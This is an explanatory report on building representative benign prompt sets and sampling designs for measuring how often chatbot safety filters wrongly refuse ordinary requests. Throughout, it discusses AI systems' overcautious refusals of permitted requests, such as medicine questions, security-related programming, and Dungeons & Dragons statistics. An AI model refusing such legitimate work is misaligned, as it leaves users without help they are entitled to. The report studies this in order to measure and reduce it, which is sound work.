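A developer's logs are the most direct sampling frame, the pool of conversations from which test prompts are drawn, but the usable part is smaller than the traffic. The roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed date from August 2025 to March 2026, and all come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out:

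- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations
- messages sent through the API
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process
- messages from OpenAI's own employees.

They therefore describe their results as most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic". The missing messages are unlikely to resemble the rest. People may well choose a temporary chat for an embarrassing medical question, and many users would attach a contract or blood test results rather than type them out. A log sample without these messages probably has too few borderline prompts.

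The usage study by Chatterji and colleagues also leaves out people who were not logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that were closed or banned. Excluding banned accounts probably makes the sample more benign than the actual traffic. The age limit removes a group that may be subject to a different safety policy.

Privacy rules also limit what the developer's staff can do with the remaining messages. Nobody on the usage study read any of them. Software removed personal details, and a language model assigned each message to a category. This is enough to count topics, but it would not let a tester read a blocked prompt to check whether it was benign. To compare the model's categories with human judgement, the team used messages from WildChat, whose contributors had agreed to publication.

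### Public collections

WildChat's publishers gave people free access to ChatGPT through pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations. In exchange, users agreed to have their chats collected and released. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as one million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), the publishers used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses, and replaced each IP address with a scrambled code.

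The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined a random sample of roughly 100,000 of them. About 67% had two user turns or fewer, and in 3% the user sent only a single greeting. These short conversations make up a smaller share of messages, somewhere between 27% and 54% if the sample has the collection's average of 2.5 turns.

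Sheahan and Carroll had expected that people who volunteered their chats might hold back sensitive ones. The collection also contains few of the long, tool-using tasks that people now give AI agents, although it predicts many faults of deployed models fairly well.

The people who found WildChat's pages were not typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared conversations from before September 2024 with those of Bing Copilot users, whom they grouped by the number of days on which they were active. These are some of the differences in subject:

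| Subject | WildChat, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 26 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Health and medicine | 4.7% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Computers and electronics | 2.9% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Home and car | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Overall, even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's most active ones. Copilot is an imperfect comparison because it is tied to a search engine and people use it to look things up. But the gaps in creative writing and programming are too wide for that to explain them fully, and Hicke and Tomlinson think the Hugging Face pages attracted unusually proficient users. A filter that wrongly blocks violent fiction would look worse on WildChat than on Copilot's traffic, and one that wrongly blocks car repair questions would look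 better.

A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but contains a great deal of automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of its conversations began with a template, which they defined as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a playful character for a group chat in the game Blockman Go. Another has the model decide whether a text is a job advertisement. The traffic is also concentrated. The researchers removed 3,099 internet addresses that looked like shared networks or had more than 161 conversations each, and these accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total.

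Automated prompts are ordinary in API traffic, but they don't belong in a set meant to represent people typing into an app, and they can mislead researchers who study those people. Ma and colleagues found that self-expression, which includes chitchat and role play, was generally below 10% of Australian conversations until late 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. They suggest that users were broadening what they did with ChatGPT. Programs that post chatty messages could produce the same rise, and greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns per conversation, which is consistent with automation. Removing the templated prompts and recalculating the shares would help to settle the question.

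Two other collections come from a group then called LMSYS, which ran a public demonstration of the open model Vicuna and a site called Chatbot Arena. LMSYS-Chat-1M has one million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. The users had accepted terms that allowed their conversations to be released. The publishers tried to remove personal details but kept unsafe conversations for research. Arena visitors saw two anonymous models answer the same prompt and voted for the better reply, so presumably many of them were trying to expose a model's mistakes.

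ToxicChat's roughly 10,000 prompts come from the Vicuna demonstration and also date from 2023. Few of them are toxic, but some are attempts to trick the model, so *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used the collection as one source of known attacks for its filter to recognise.

A newer public dataset, *sharetrawl* (2026), gathers conversations that people have published through chatbots' share links. By September 2026 it had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. Its maintainers update it weekly and require users to delete any conversation the maintainers report as removed. The sample is biased because people are more likely to share a funny or impressive exchange than a request to reword an email. They may also not have considered that a conversation they shared could be used for research.

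### Prompts written by people or models for a dataset

Prompts written for a dataset avoid most privacy problems. In March and April 2023, for example, the software company Databricks had thousands of its employees write about 15,000 instructions with answers, under headings such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions. The employees knew that the company would publish their work, so there was little private information to remove. But the mix of prompts reflects the headings and what the employees thought to write. Someone inventing a request at work is unlikely to write "it still doesn't work" or paste in a page of error messages, as real users often do.

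Asking a model for prompts takes even less work. For the harmless half of their test, Chang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the instruction "Please generate 10 legal and unharmful prompts" and repeated it until they had enough unique ones. Typical results were requests for a short email asking a professor for more time and for the differences between renewable and non-renewable energy. The set had 1,000 prompts, 100 of which gave the chatbot a role to play as well as a task.

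A model wrote these prompts, so the set has no users, country or date in the usual sense. It represents what one model produces when asked for harmless prompts, and the words "legal and unharmful" in the request steer the model away from the subjects where filters make mistakes. A model that writes ten prompts at once can make them differ from each other, but each new request starts afresh and may return to the same few themes. Discarding exact repeats does not solve this, because it would keep both a prompt about emailing a professor for an extension and one about emailing a professor after a missed exam.

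The researchers' own filter wrongly flagged 1.6% of the set, while the guard classifier Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. Those rates depend heavily on the share of role-play prompts, which the researchers chose. Their filter compares each prompt with known attacks, many of which begin by giving the model a character. Both of the published false alarms are role-play prompts, one involving a software engineer mentoring interns and the other a travel guide in Rome. If all 16 false alarms were role-play prompts, including 200 such prompts in the set instead of 100 would have doubled the filter's rate to 3.2%.

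### What routine filters remove

Researchers nearly always clean a collection of prompts before testing with it, and each step changes the population. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) used Chatbot Arena conversations to build a benign set for an attack detector. They removed prompts flagged as toxic, prompts that were not instructions, and prompts with a length under 20 (presumably in characters), which they considered incomplete. They then drew 100 prompts for testing and used the rest to set the detector's threshold.

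The researchers had good reason for the second step, because the harmful prompts in the study were all instructions and the detector could otherwise have succeeded merely by telling instructions from other messages. But the resulting set is badly skewed as a sample of ordinary traffic. The length rule would remove normal ways to continue a conversation, such as "thanks", "10 more" and "now in French", as well as greetings like the "hello!" in the blocked Claude Fable 5 session. A threshold set without short messages may be wrong for them.

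Several filters in a row can leave a small and peculiar remainder. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes how its researchers prepared WildChat-4.8M for training models that imitate users. The publishers had already removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full collection. The researchers then made further cuts:

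| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Published version without toxic conversations | 3,199,860 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 2,869,082 |
| Remove conversations already in the original WildChat | 2,110,103 |
| Keep only English | 1,016,665 |
| Remove conversations with much-repeated seven-word sequences | 247,830 |

Filtering left less than 8% of the published version. That remainder may suit the training of imitation users, but it would be a poor estimate of ordinary traffic. The language step alone removed more than half of what was left at that point. Ma and colleagues counted 65 languages in the Australian conversations, and only 60.7% of those conversations were in English, even though most Australian institutions work in English. A false-refusal rate from an English set does not measure how a filter treats Persian or Chinese.

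Whether to remove repeats is harder to judge. If 3% of users' conversations are greetings, a representative set should have 3% greetings, but removing duplicates would leave only a handful. Yet if one program sent the same instructions 200,000 times, keeping them all would let a single customer dominate the set. Hicke and Tomlinson's definition of a template can separate these cases because it covers only long shared openings, not short greetings.

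Some prompts that look like tests are part of ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge whether conversations were real or part of an evaluation, and it classified 5.38% of genuine ChatGPT conversations as evaluations. Many of these seem to have come from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. A filter that removed everything resembling an exam question would therefore remove real students' prompts along with the tests.

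### What people use chatbots for

Testers can compare a public prompt set with usage studies. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance (advice tailored to the user), seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Tutoring alone accounted for 10.2% of messages and programming for 4.2%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%.

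Ma and colleagues applied the same categories to the Australian part of WildChat and compared the results with OpenAI's published worldwide figures. "Doing" covers requests for a piece of work, such as a draft or code, "asking" covers requests for information or advice, and "expressing" covers everything else.

| Category | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
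| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Some of these gaps may reflect differences between the sources more than anything particular to Australians. WildChat includes unusual users and automated traffic, and the two sources cover different periods. Ma and colleagues also describe academic tasks as work, whereas OpenAI's usage study used a classifier for work or employment, so homework may explain part of the gap in the first row. The share of work-related conversations also varies widely between countries within WildChat, from 40.9% for the United Kingdom to 83.8% for China in samples of 8,000 conversations.

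The shortage of "asking" prompts is the most worrying gap for a benign set, because questions about medicines, symptoms or legal trouble are often requests for advice, and a cautious system is likely to refuse them wrongly. If WildChat as a whole has a third as many requests for information and advice as ChatGPT, as its Australian part does, a random sample from it will contain too few of these prompts.

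Worldwide averages also hide differences between countries. A 2026 study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that personal use was the most common kind in all four countries and that coursework was about as common as work. Expressive conversations had grown to roughly a fifth of the total in each. When the researchers grouped each country's conversations without fixed categories, they found uses, including religious questions and ways to earn money online, that OpenAI's scheme puts into broader categories. A benign set could therefore match the worldwide topic shares and still contain no religious questions.

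OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from personal plans. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use because they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time and that its users are becoming more diverse. Both trends make a 2023 sample less representative each year.

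Other companies' chatbots attract different users. Chatterji and colleagues contrast programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages with a 2025 Anthropic study by Kunal Handa and colleagues, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The first figure covers all messages and the second only conversations about work. But even among ChatGPT's work-related messages, technical help of every kind made up just over 10% in July 2025, so a wide gap remains. A benign set that mirrored traffic on ChatGPT's personal plans would therefore have had far too few programming prompts to estimate how often Claude's filters blocked its users.

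## Choosing a compact set by sampling, clustering and weighting

A sampling frame may hold a million messages, but a tester may have time to examine the replies to only one or two thousand. The simplest way to choose them is at random, with every message equally likely to be selected. Apart from chance variation, the sample will be representative of the frame. The share of its benign prompts that the system refuses therefore directly estimates the false-refusal rate across the frame, without embeddings, clusters or weights.

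An evenly spread sample is suited to finding out which kinds of benign request the system refuses and how often it refuses each kind. The tester either takes a fixed number of prompts from each cluster or sets a minimum distance between any two chosen prompts. Suppose a filter blocks 30% of questions from parents whose child has swallowed a cleaning product. If a representative sample contains only one such question, the filter will probably let it through. An evenly spread sample with ten of them would produce about three blocks, all in the same cluster.

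*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked an automatic judge against human experts on an evenly spread sample. The researchers took 15 items from each of nine models and spread them across the judge's possible scores, so that the estimates for each group would be comparably precise. They warn that the results describe the judge on that sample, not its average agreement with experts over the benchmark's raw output. Similarly, the overall refusal rate on an evenly spread prompt set is not a guide to everyday use until the tester has weighted it.

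### The clustering pipeline

The first step is usually to remove duplicates. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the prompts behind 135,634 votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found more than 1,000 bare greetings and 205 versions of a trick question about how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". Near-identical prompts can form their own cluster, and a sample spread evenly across clusters would then give the trick question as many places as a whole field such as tax advice. Testers who remove duplicates should record how many copies each remaining prompt stands for, because the weights depend on that count.

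Next, a model turns each prompt into an embedding. Jung and colleagues first had a language model write a short English description of each prompt's topic, then embedded the description, so that prompts would group by meaning rather than by shared words. This also helps group similar requests in different languages. In a benign set, however, the descriptions can hide look-alikes. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" might be described as "stopping a running program" and grouped with ordinary programming questions, although a filter may react to the word "kill". A tester concerned about wording should embed the original text.

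Long prompts are also hard to embed well. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) used some embedding models that accept only about 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so they split longer prompts into pieces and averaged the pieces' embeddings. If a tester did this to a long conversation prefix, the final message, which the chatbot has to answer, might barely affect the average.

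The optional third step is to shorten the embeddings. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and describes each prompt by its position along them. Kjorvezir and colleagues cut embeddings to 50 numbers this way for one of their comparisons. Other methods reduce each embedding to two numbers and plot the prompts on a map, which is useful for browsing. But the map distorts many of the distances between prompts, so it is safer to find the clusters before drawing the map.

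The tester then clusters the embeddings, most often with an algorithm called k-means. The tester chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the embeddings. It assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its prompts, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every prompt ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles no other prompt in the frame.

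There is no correct value of *k*. Jung and colleagues tried six values from 100 to 600. Larger values gave more specific topics but left fewer prompts in each, which made it harder to tell two models apart, so they chose 400 as a compromise. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, start with more clusters than they expect to need. A language model then looks at samples from the two most similar clusters and decides whether to merge them. This repeats until the model rejects every remaining merger.

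Density methods, such as HDBSCAN, look for crowded regions separated by emptier space. Roughly, the program measures how close each prompt is to its neighbours, links prompts in crowded areas, and keeps the groups that hold together over a range of distances and reach a minimum size. It sets the remaining prompts aside as outliers. The tester does not have to choose *k*, but must set the minimum size and decide what to do with the outliers. Treating them as one more group and drawing from it at random is better than discarding them, which would remove many of the most unusual requests in the traffic.

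### The most central prompt or a random one

The last step is to pick prompts from each cluster. One option is to take the prompt whose embedding is closest to the cluster's centre. This prompt is typical of its cluster, and anyone who repeats the procedure on the same clusters will get the same one, so it is a good choice for showing a colleague what a cluster contains.

A cluster's most central prompt is a poor choice for estimating false refusals, which are likely to involve untypical wording. Imagine a cluster of 500 questions about medicines, in which a filter wrongly blocks the 15 that mention an overdose, a false-refusal rate of 3%. The most central prompt is probably a routine question about dosage, so a tester who uses only that prompt will record a rate of zero every time. A random pick has a 3% chance of being one of the 15, so estimates from random picks are right on average,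 though a single pick reveals very little. The tester needs at least two random picks from a cluster to measure how much its prompts vary.

### Choosing by distance alone

Two other methods use the distances between prompts directly, without clustering. Greedy farthest-point selection, also called k-center selection, starts from any prompt. At each step, the program measures how far each remaining prompt is from the nearest prompt already in the set, and adds the one with the greatest distance. It stops when the set is large enough.

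The maximum independent set method uses a threshold distance, θ. The program links every two prompts that are no more than θ apart, then looks for the largest set in which no two prompts are linked. All the chosen prompts are therefore more than θ apart, and θ determines how many there are. Finding the largest set exactly can take impractically long for big pools, so programs often use a shortcut. They choose the prompt with the fewest links, remove it and the prompts linked to it from the pool, and repeat until the pool is empty.

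Both methods are easy to run by hand if the prompts lie on a line. Let A, B, C and D be four questions about Python at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. E, at 7, is a request for a spreadsheet formula, and F, at 12, is about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. Farthest-point selection, starting from A, goes like this:

| Chosen so far | B's distance to the nearest chosen prompt | C's | D's | E's | F's | Next choice |
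|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 | F |
| A, F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | – | E |
| A, F, E | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – | D |

A set of four would be A, F, E and D. Starting from any other Python question also leads to F and then E.

For the independent set, a threshold of 1.5 links A to B, B to C, and C to D. E and F have no links, so the shortcut takes them first. A and D tie with one link each, so it takes A, which comes first alphabetically, and deletes A's neighbour B. C and D are now linked only to each other, so it takes C and deletes D. The result is E, F, A and C. No larger set is possible, because any three of the four Python questions would include a linked pair. A threshold of 3.5 would link all four Python questions to one another, so the set could include only one of them along with E and F.

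Python accounts for one in three prompts in that smaller set, compared with two in three in the pool. The smaller set always includes every isolated prompt. Some will be rare and important requests like F, but others will be garbled text or a page of error messages, so the tester should read them.

The tester could correct the proportions by counting the Python question four times and the other two once each. That would give the right false-refusal rate only if the system treats all four Python questions alike. Researchers can measure whether a system does treat close neighbours alike.

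### Benchmark compression

Kjorvezir and colleagues measured it while testing how far independent sets could shorten four benchmarks of AI capability: GPQA (446 difficult science questions), IFEval (541 tests of following instructions), and 1,000 prompts each from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics). They took the scores of 66 models from a public leaderboard. They combined six embedding models, three distance measures, six thresholds and four programs for finding independent sets, which gave 2,558 configurations across the four benchmarks.

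For each configuration, they ranked the 66 models by score on the shortened benchmark and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The thresholds were percentiles, so the 10th percentile links the closest tenth of all pairs.

Mild pruning preserved the rankings well. With thresholds at the 10th and 20th percentiles, the subsets omitted 64% to 82% of the prompts, and the average correlations were 0.978 and 0.967. At the 95th percentile, only about 11 prompts remained on average, and the correlation fell to 0.672. The top of the ranking was preserved less well than the ranking as a whole. Roughly four of the five best models stayed in the top five at the mildest setting, and about two did at the most severe.

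The researchers compared their recommended configuration, which uses the 20th percentile, with 1,000 random subsets of the same size for each benchmark. The random subsets had slightly lower error on average, where error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on the subset and on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rank correlation, independent set | Rank correlation, random | Error, independent set | Error, random |
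|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The correlations are nearly equal, but the independent sets' errors are 1.6 to 3 times as large. Across all 2,558 configurations, only about 16% of random subsets of the same size were further from the full ranking than the median independent set.

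The larger errors result from spreading the prompts out. In one MMLU-Pro subset, mathematics fell from 12.5% of the prompts to 6.4%, while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. The subset was more balanced than the full benchmark, but the models' overall scores depend on the original mix. Of the other methods the researchers tried at the same threshold, farthest-point selection reached an average correlation of 0.982 and choosing central prompts reached 0.987, compared with 0.986 for random choice. Central prompts are evidently good enough for ranking models, even if they are weak at estimating rare failures.

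To test whether neighbouring prompts were interchangeable, the researchers paired each discarded prompt with the nearest one they had kept. On GPQA, a model got both prompts right or both wrong in 58.2% of cases, compared with 57.7% for control pairs that had the same category and similar difficulty but were not neighbours. The gap was no bigger on MMLU-Pro (64.2% and 64.0%) or Omni-MATH (62.5% for both). Neighbours tended to share a category and, weakly, a level of difficulty. Beyond that, a model's result on the kept prompt barely helped predict its result on the discarded one.

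This study did not test safety, so its relevance to benign sets is an inference. Accuracy on these benchmarks ranged from 7% to 95%, and a subset of 284 questions can separate models that differ so widely. If a chatbot refuses 0.28% of benign prompts, 284 prompts would produce less than one refusal on average. Rankings are also easier to estimate than rates, because an error that shifts every model's score by the same amount does not change their order.

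The finding about neighbours probably carries over, since a filter may block one benign prompt and allow another that is very close to it. Testers could check this on their own systems. They should count only pairs in which the filter blocks at least one prompt, because almost all other pairs will agree simply because both prompts get through.

Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that heavy pruning may leave out rare capabilities, which matters most in safety-critical evaluation. They also warn that someone could try many configurations and publish the subset that makes a particular model look good. To prevent this, they recommend fixing and disclosing the configuration before running the test, which would be just as sensible for a developer that reports its own false-refusal rate.

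### Weighting the clusters

A tester who has drawn prompts at random within each cluster can recover the rate for the whole traffic by weighting each cluster's rate by its share. If *W*ₕ is the share of cluster *h* and *p*ₕ its false-refusal rate, the overall rate is the sum of *W*ₕ*p*ₕ over all the clusters. Here is an example with three:

| Cluster | Share of benign traffic | False-refusal rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
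|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| Questions about medicines | 9% | 1% | 0.09 points |
| Computer security | 1% | 10% | 0.10 points |
| All | 100% | | 0.28% |

The unweighted mean of the three rates is 3.7%, about 13 times too high. A tester who put 1,000 prompts from each cluster into a set and reported the unweighted share of refusals would make this mistake.

The shares must come from the traffic before duplicates are removed, and they must count whatever the rate describes, whether messages, conversations or users. Small clusters need particular care. If computer security were really 2% of the traffic and everyday requests 89%, the overall rate would be 0.38%.

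*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calculates a model's overall failure rate with the same kind of weighted sum, and also lets the automatic judge's error rates differ between groups. This is useful for benign sets because a judge may classify answers about recipes correctly but misclassify a cautious answer about medicines as a refusal. A single correction for the judge's errors would then be wrong for both clusters.

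Weights can also correct a sample after some prompts have been lost. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles, but some prompts yielded no usable version, so the remaining set might have been easier or harder than the original. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original prompts into ten bands of difficulty and weighted the results so that each band kept its original share. A tester whose screening has removed a third of the medicine questions could restore that cluster's share in the same way. But if that third were the borderline questions, the reweighted cluster would still lack them.

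The weights are partly a choice about whose needs count. Jung and colleagues found that model rankings on LMArena varied with the subject of the prompts, about 30% of which concerned programming and software development. An operator with few programmer users could reasonably give those prompts less weight and end up with a different model ranked first.

### When stratified sampling helps, and what large weights cost

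Statisticians call the groups strata, and drawing separately from each one is stratified sampling. It lowers the variance of the estimate, meaning how much it would change from one sample to another, but only when failure rates differ between strata. If the tester draws *n* prompts and gives each stratum its proportional share, the variance is lower than with simple random sampling by the sum of *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)² divided by *n*, where *p* is the overall rate.

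When failures are rare, proportional strata usually reduce the variance only slightly. In the example, the clusters' false refusal rates differ a hundredfold, but the variance falls by less than 4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which prompts within each cluster the system will refuse. Even if every false refusal were in the computer security cluster, giving it a rate of 28%, proportional strata would cut the variance by only 28%.

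Changing how many prompts each stratum gets can do more. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the number proportional to the stratum's share multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes, which for a refusal rate *p*ₕ is √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). These are the results for 3,000 prompts, with the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's chance error, in percentage points:

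| Design | Everyday | Medicines | Security | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 2,700 | about 270 | about 30 | 0.096 |
| Proportional strata | 2,700 | 270 | 30 | 0.095 |
| Equal strata | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.095 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,112 | 665 | 223 | 0.074 |

A simple random sample would need about 5,100 prompts to match the Neyman design. Equal strata don't worsen the overall estimate here, and they are far better for studying the security cluster. The standard error of that cluster's rate is about 1 point with 1,000 prompts and 5.5 points with 30.

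Equal strata suit this example because the small clusters also have high failure rates. If the rate were 0.28% in all three clusters, equal strata would give almost 2.5 times the variance of a simple random sample, so the 3,000 prompts would be only as precise as about 1,220 drawn at random. This is because the everyday prompts, a third of the set, would carry 90% of the weight. One refusal among them adds 0.09 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.001 for a refusal in the security cluster. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights.

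A weakness of Neyman allocation is that the tester needs to guess the failure rates in advance. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), which tested these designs on image models, found that Neyman allocation brought large improvements on some tasks but did worse than the baseline on others. Proportional allocation gave smaller but steadier gains.

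In the same experiments, strata based on predictions of how the model would perform gave more precise estimates than strata based on clusters of embeddings. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) explains that the ideal strata depend on how widely the true results vary around the predicted ones, which nobody can observe before people have labelled the data. The practical substitute is to stratify by the predictions themselves, along with other features that a computer can measure.

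A guard classifier's own harmfulness score is the obvious predictor of which prompts it will block. Scoring the whole sampling frame takes little compute, and the tester can then sort the prompts into bands by score. People then read a large share of the blocked prompts to see which were benign. The main model's refusals are harder to predict, and finding them requires generating and judging a full reply to each prompt, so allocating the sample carefully saves the most work there.

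*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 models that classify computer code, for example by whether it contains a security flaw. Measures of a model's uncertainty were effective at finding its mistakes early, while features based on its internal representation of the code gave more robust estimates of accuracy. The results varied a lot between tasks and models, so a tester with a new chatbot should try a selection method on a small scale before relying on it.

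### TRACE's uneven strata

Designers of safety tests often stratify harmful prompts carefully and benign ones hardly at all. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for guard classifiers that covers prompts, replies and the reasoning some models write before replying. They sorted the harmful prompts by nine kinds of risk and two languages, English and Chinese, which gave 18 strata. The benign prompts, from WildChat, had two strata, one for each language. They drew 1% at random from each stratum, 1,993 prompts in total. After three language models voted on the labels, 43% of the prompts counted as safe.

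With about 60 harmful prompts per stratum on average, a tester can see that a classifier misses hate speech more often in Chinese than in English, at least if the difference is large. The 850 or so safe prompts do not allow such comparisons. If a classifier wrongly blocked half of all questions about medicines, and these made up 2% of the safe prompts, the false positive rate would rise by one percentage point, and nothing in the design would help the tester find the cause.

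Drawing 1% from every stratum also keeps the proportions of the original pools, so the 43% mainly reflects how many prompts the two source collections contained. A more even design would cluster the WildChat prompts in each language into, say, nine subjects and draw the same number from each. This would give 18 benign strata of nearly 50 prompts each, and the weights could then restore WildChat's own mix.

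### Clio and Anthropic Insights

Chatbot companies can cluster their own traffic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for doing so at Anthropic, with a pipeline much like the one above. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out personal details. An embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers, and k-means uses these to group the summaries, sometimes into thousands of clusters. Another model reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, names the cluster, and then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. The researchers estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

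Anthropic preferred k-means because conversations seldom form distinct groups. It also tried building the hierarchy with HDBSCAN, but found that a language model gave better results. It keeps its values of *k*, the number of clusters, secret because they would help people who run networks of abusive accounts work out how much activity could escape notice.

Clio's clusters were fairly accurate. It assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects to the right broad category, but only 84% in a second set about harmful subjects. When people checked 5,904 assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. This accuracy is good enough for describing usage, but less so for weighting. If 3% of a cluster with 90% of the traffic belonged elsewhere, those conversations would outnumber a cluster with 1% of the traffic by almost three to one.

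The system helped find false alarms. The researchers grouped 500,000 conversations into clusters and compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each cluster with how concerning a language model judged it to be. The classifiers often flagged several clusters that the model judged to be of little concern. These covered résumé advice, programming questions related to security or networking, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures, a topic few testers would have thought to cover in benign prompts.

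To protect privacy, Clio leaves out of its published results any cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts. If the minimum were 100 conversations in a run of 250,000, no subject rarer than 1 in 2,500 could have a cluster of its own. Questions about swallowed cleaning products, at 0.1% of traffic, would form a cluster of 250 and be kept. A subject a tenth as common would either be dropped or, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, end up inside a larger cluster under another name. The account minimum also removes large clusters that come from a few heavy users, such as a company's automated requests.

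Anthropic does not apply these minimums when it uses Clio for its own safety investigations, so it can see small clusters that outsiders cannot. But Clio still looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues describe it as "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. The same must apply to false refusals that affect only a few people.

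A developer can build a benign set from such clusters without copying anyone's messages. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff on how they used Clio to make Claude refuse less. They looked at the topics of conversations, then hired people to write new prompts on those topics and generated others artificially. This protects users' privacy and gets the topics right, but the new prompts won't reproduce all the odd phrasing and missing context of the originals, which may be what set off the filter.

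Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and received the resulting clusters and counts, but never saw the conversations themselves. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A tester who develops clusters on a public collection and then uses them to sort private logs will probably have the same problem.

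Cluster names can also mislead. According to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues, partly because the instructions to the model favour clusters that clearly describe harm. If a question forces the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name problems in ordinary ones too. A tester who deleted every cluster with an alarming name could easily throw out benign prompts, including some of the harmful-looking ones that a filter is most likely to block.

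Future data releases will probably contain fewer rare subjects, because Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. The plan follows a test in which Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's clusters. The specialists could not identify users, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Outside testers who rely on the published clusters for a list of subjects would have to find the rarer ones elsewhere.

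## Measuring the diversity of a prompt set

Developers often describe their test sets as diverse, but the word has no agreed meaning. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) covers six years of papers with "diversity" or "diverse" in the title. It finds that researchers often measured diversity ad hoc and used inconsistent terms. The survey sorts their measures by three components of diversity from a 2007 framework by Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy.

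### Variety, balance and disparity

Variety is the number of kinds of prompt in a set, balance is how evenly the prompts are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. A few sets of eight prompts show the difference:

- **Variety.** Four questions about Python and four about recipes make two kinds. Two questions each about Python, recipes, medicines and tax make four kinds, so the second set has more variety.
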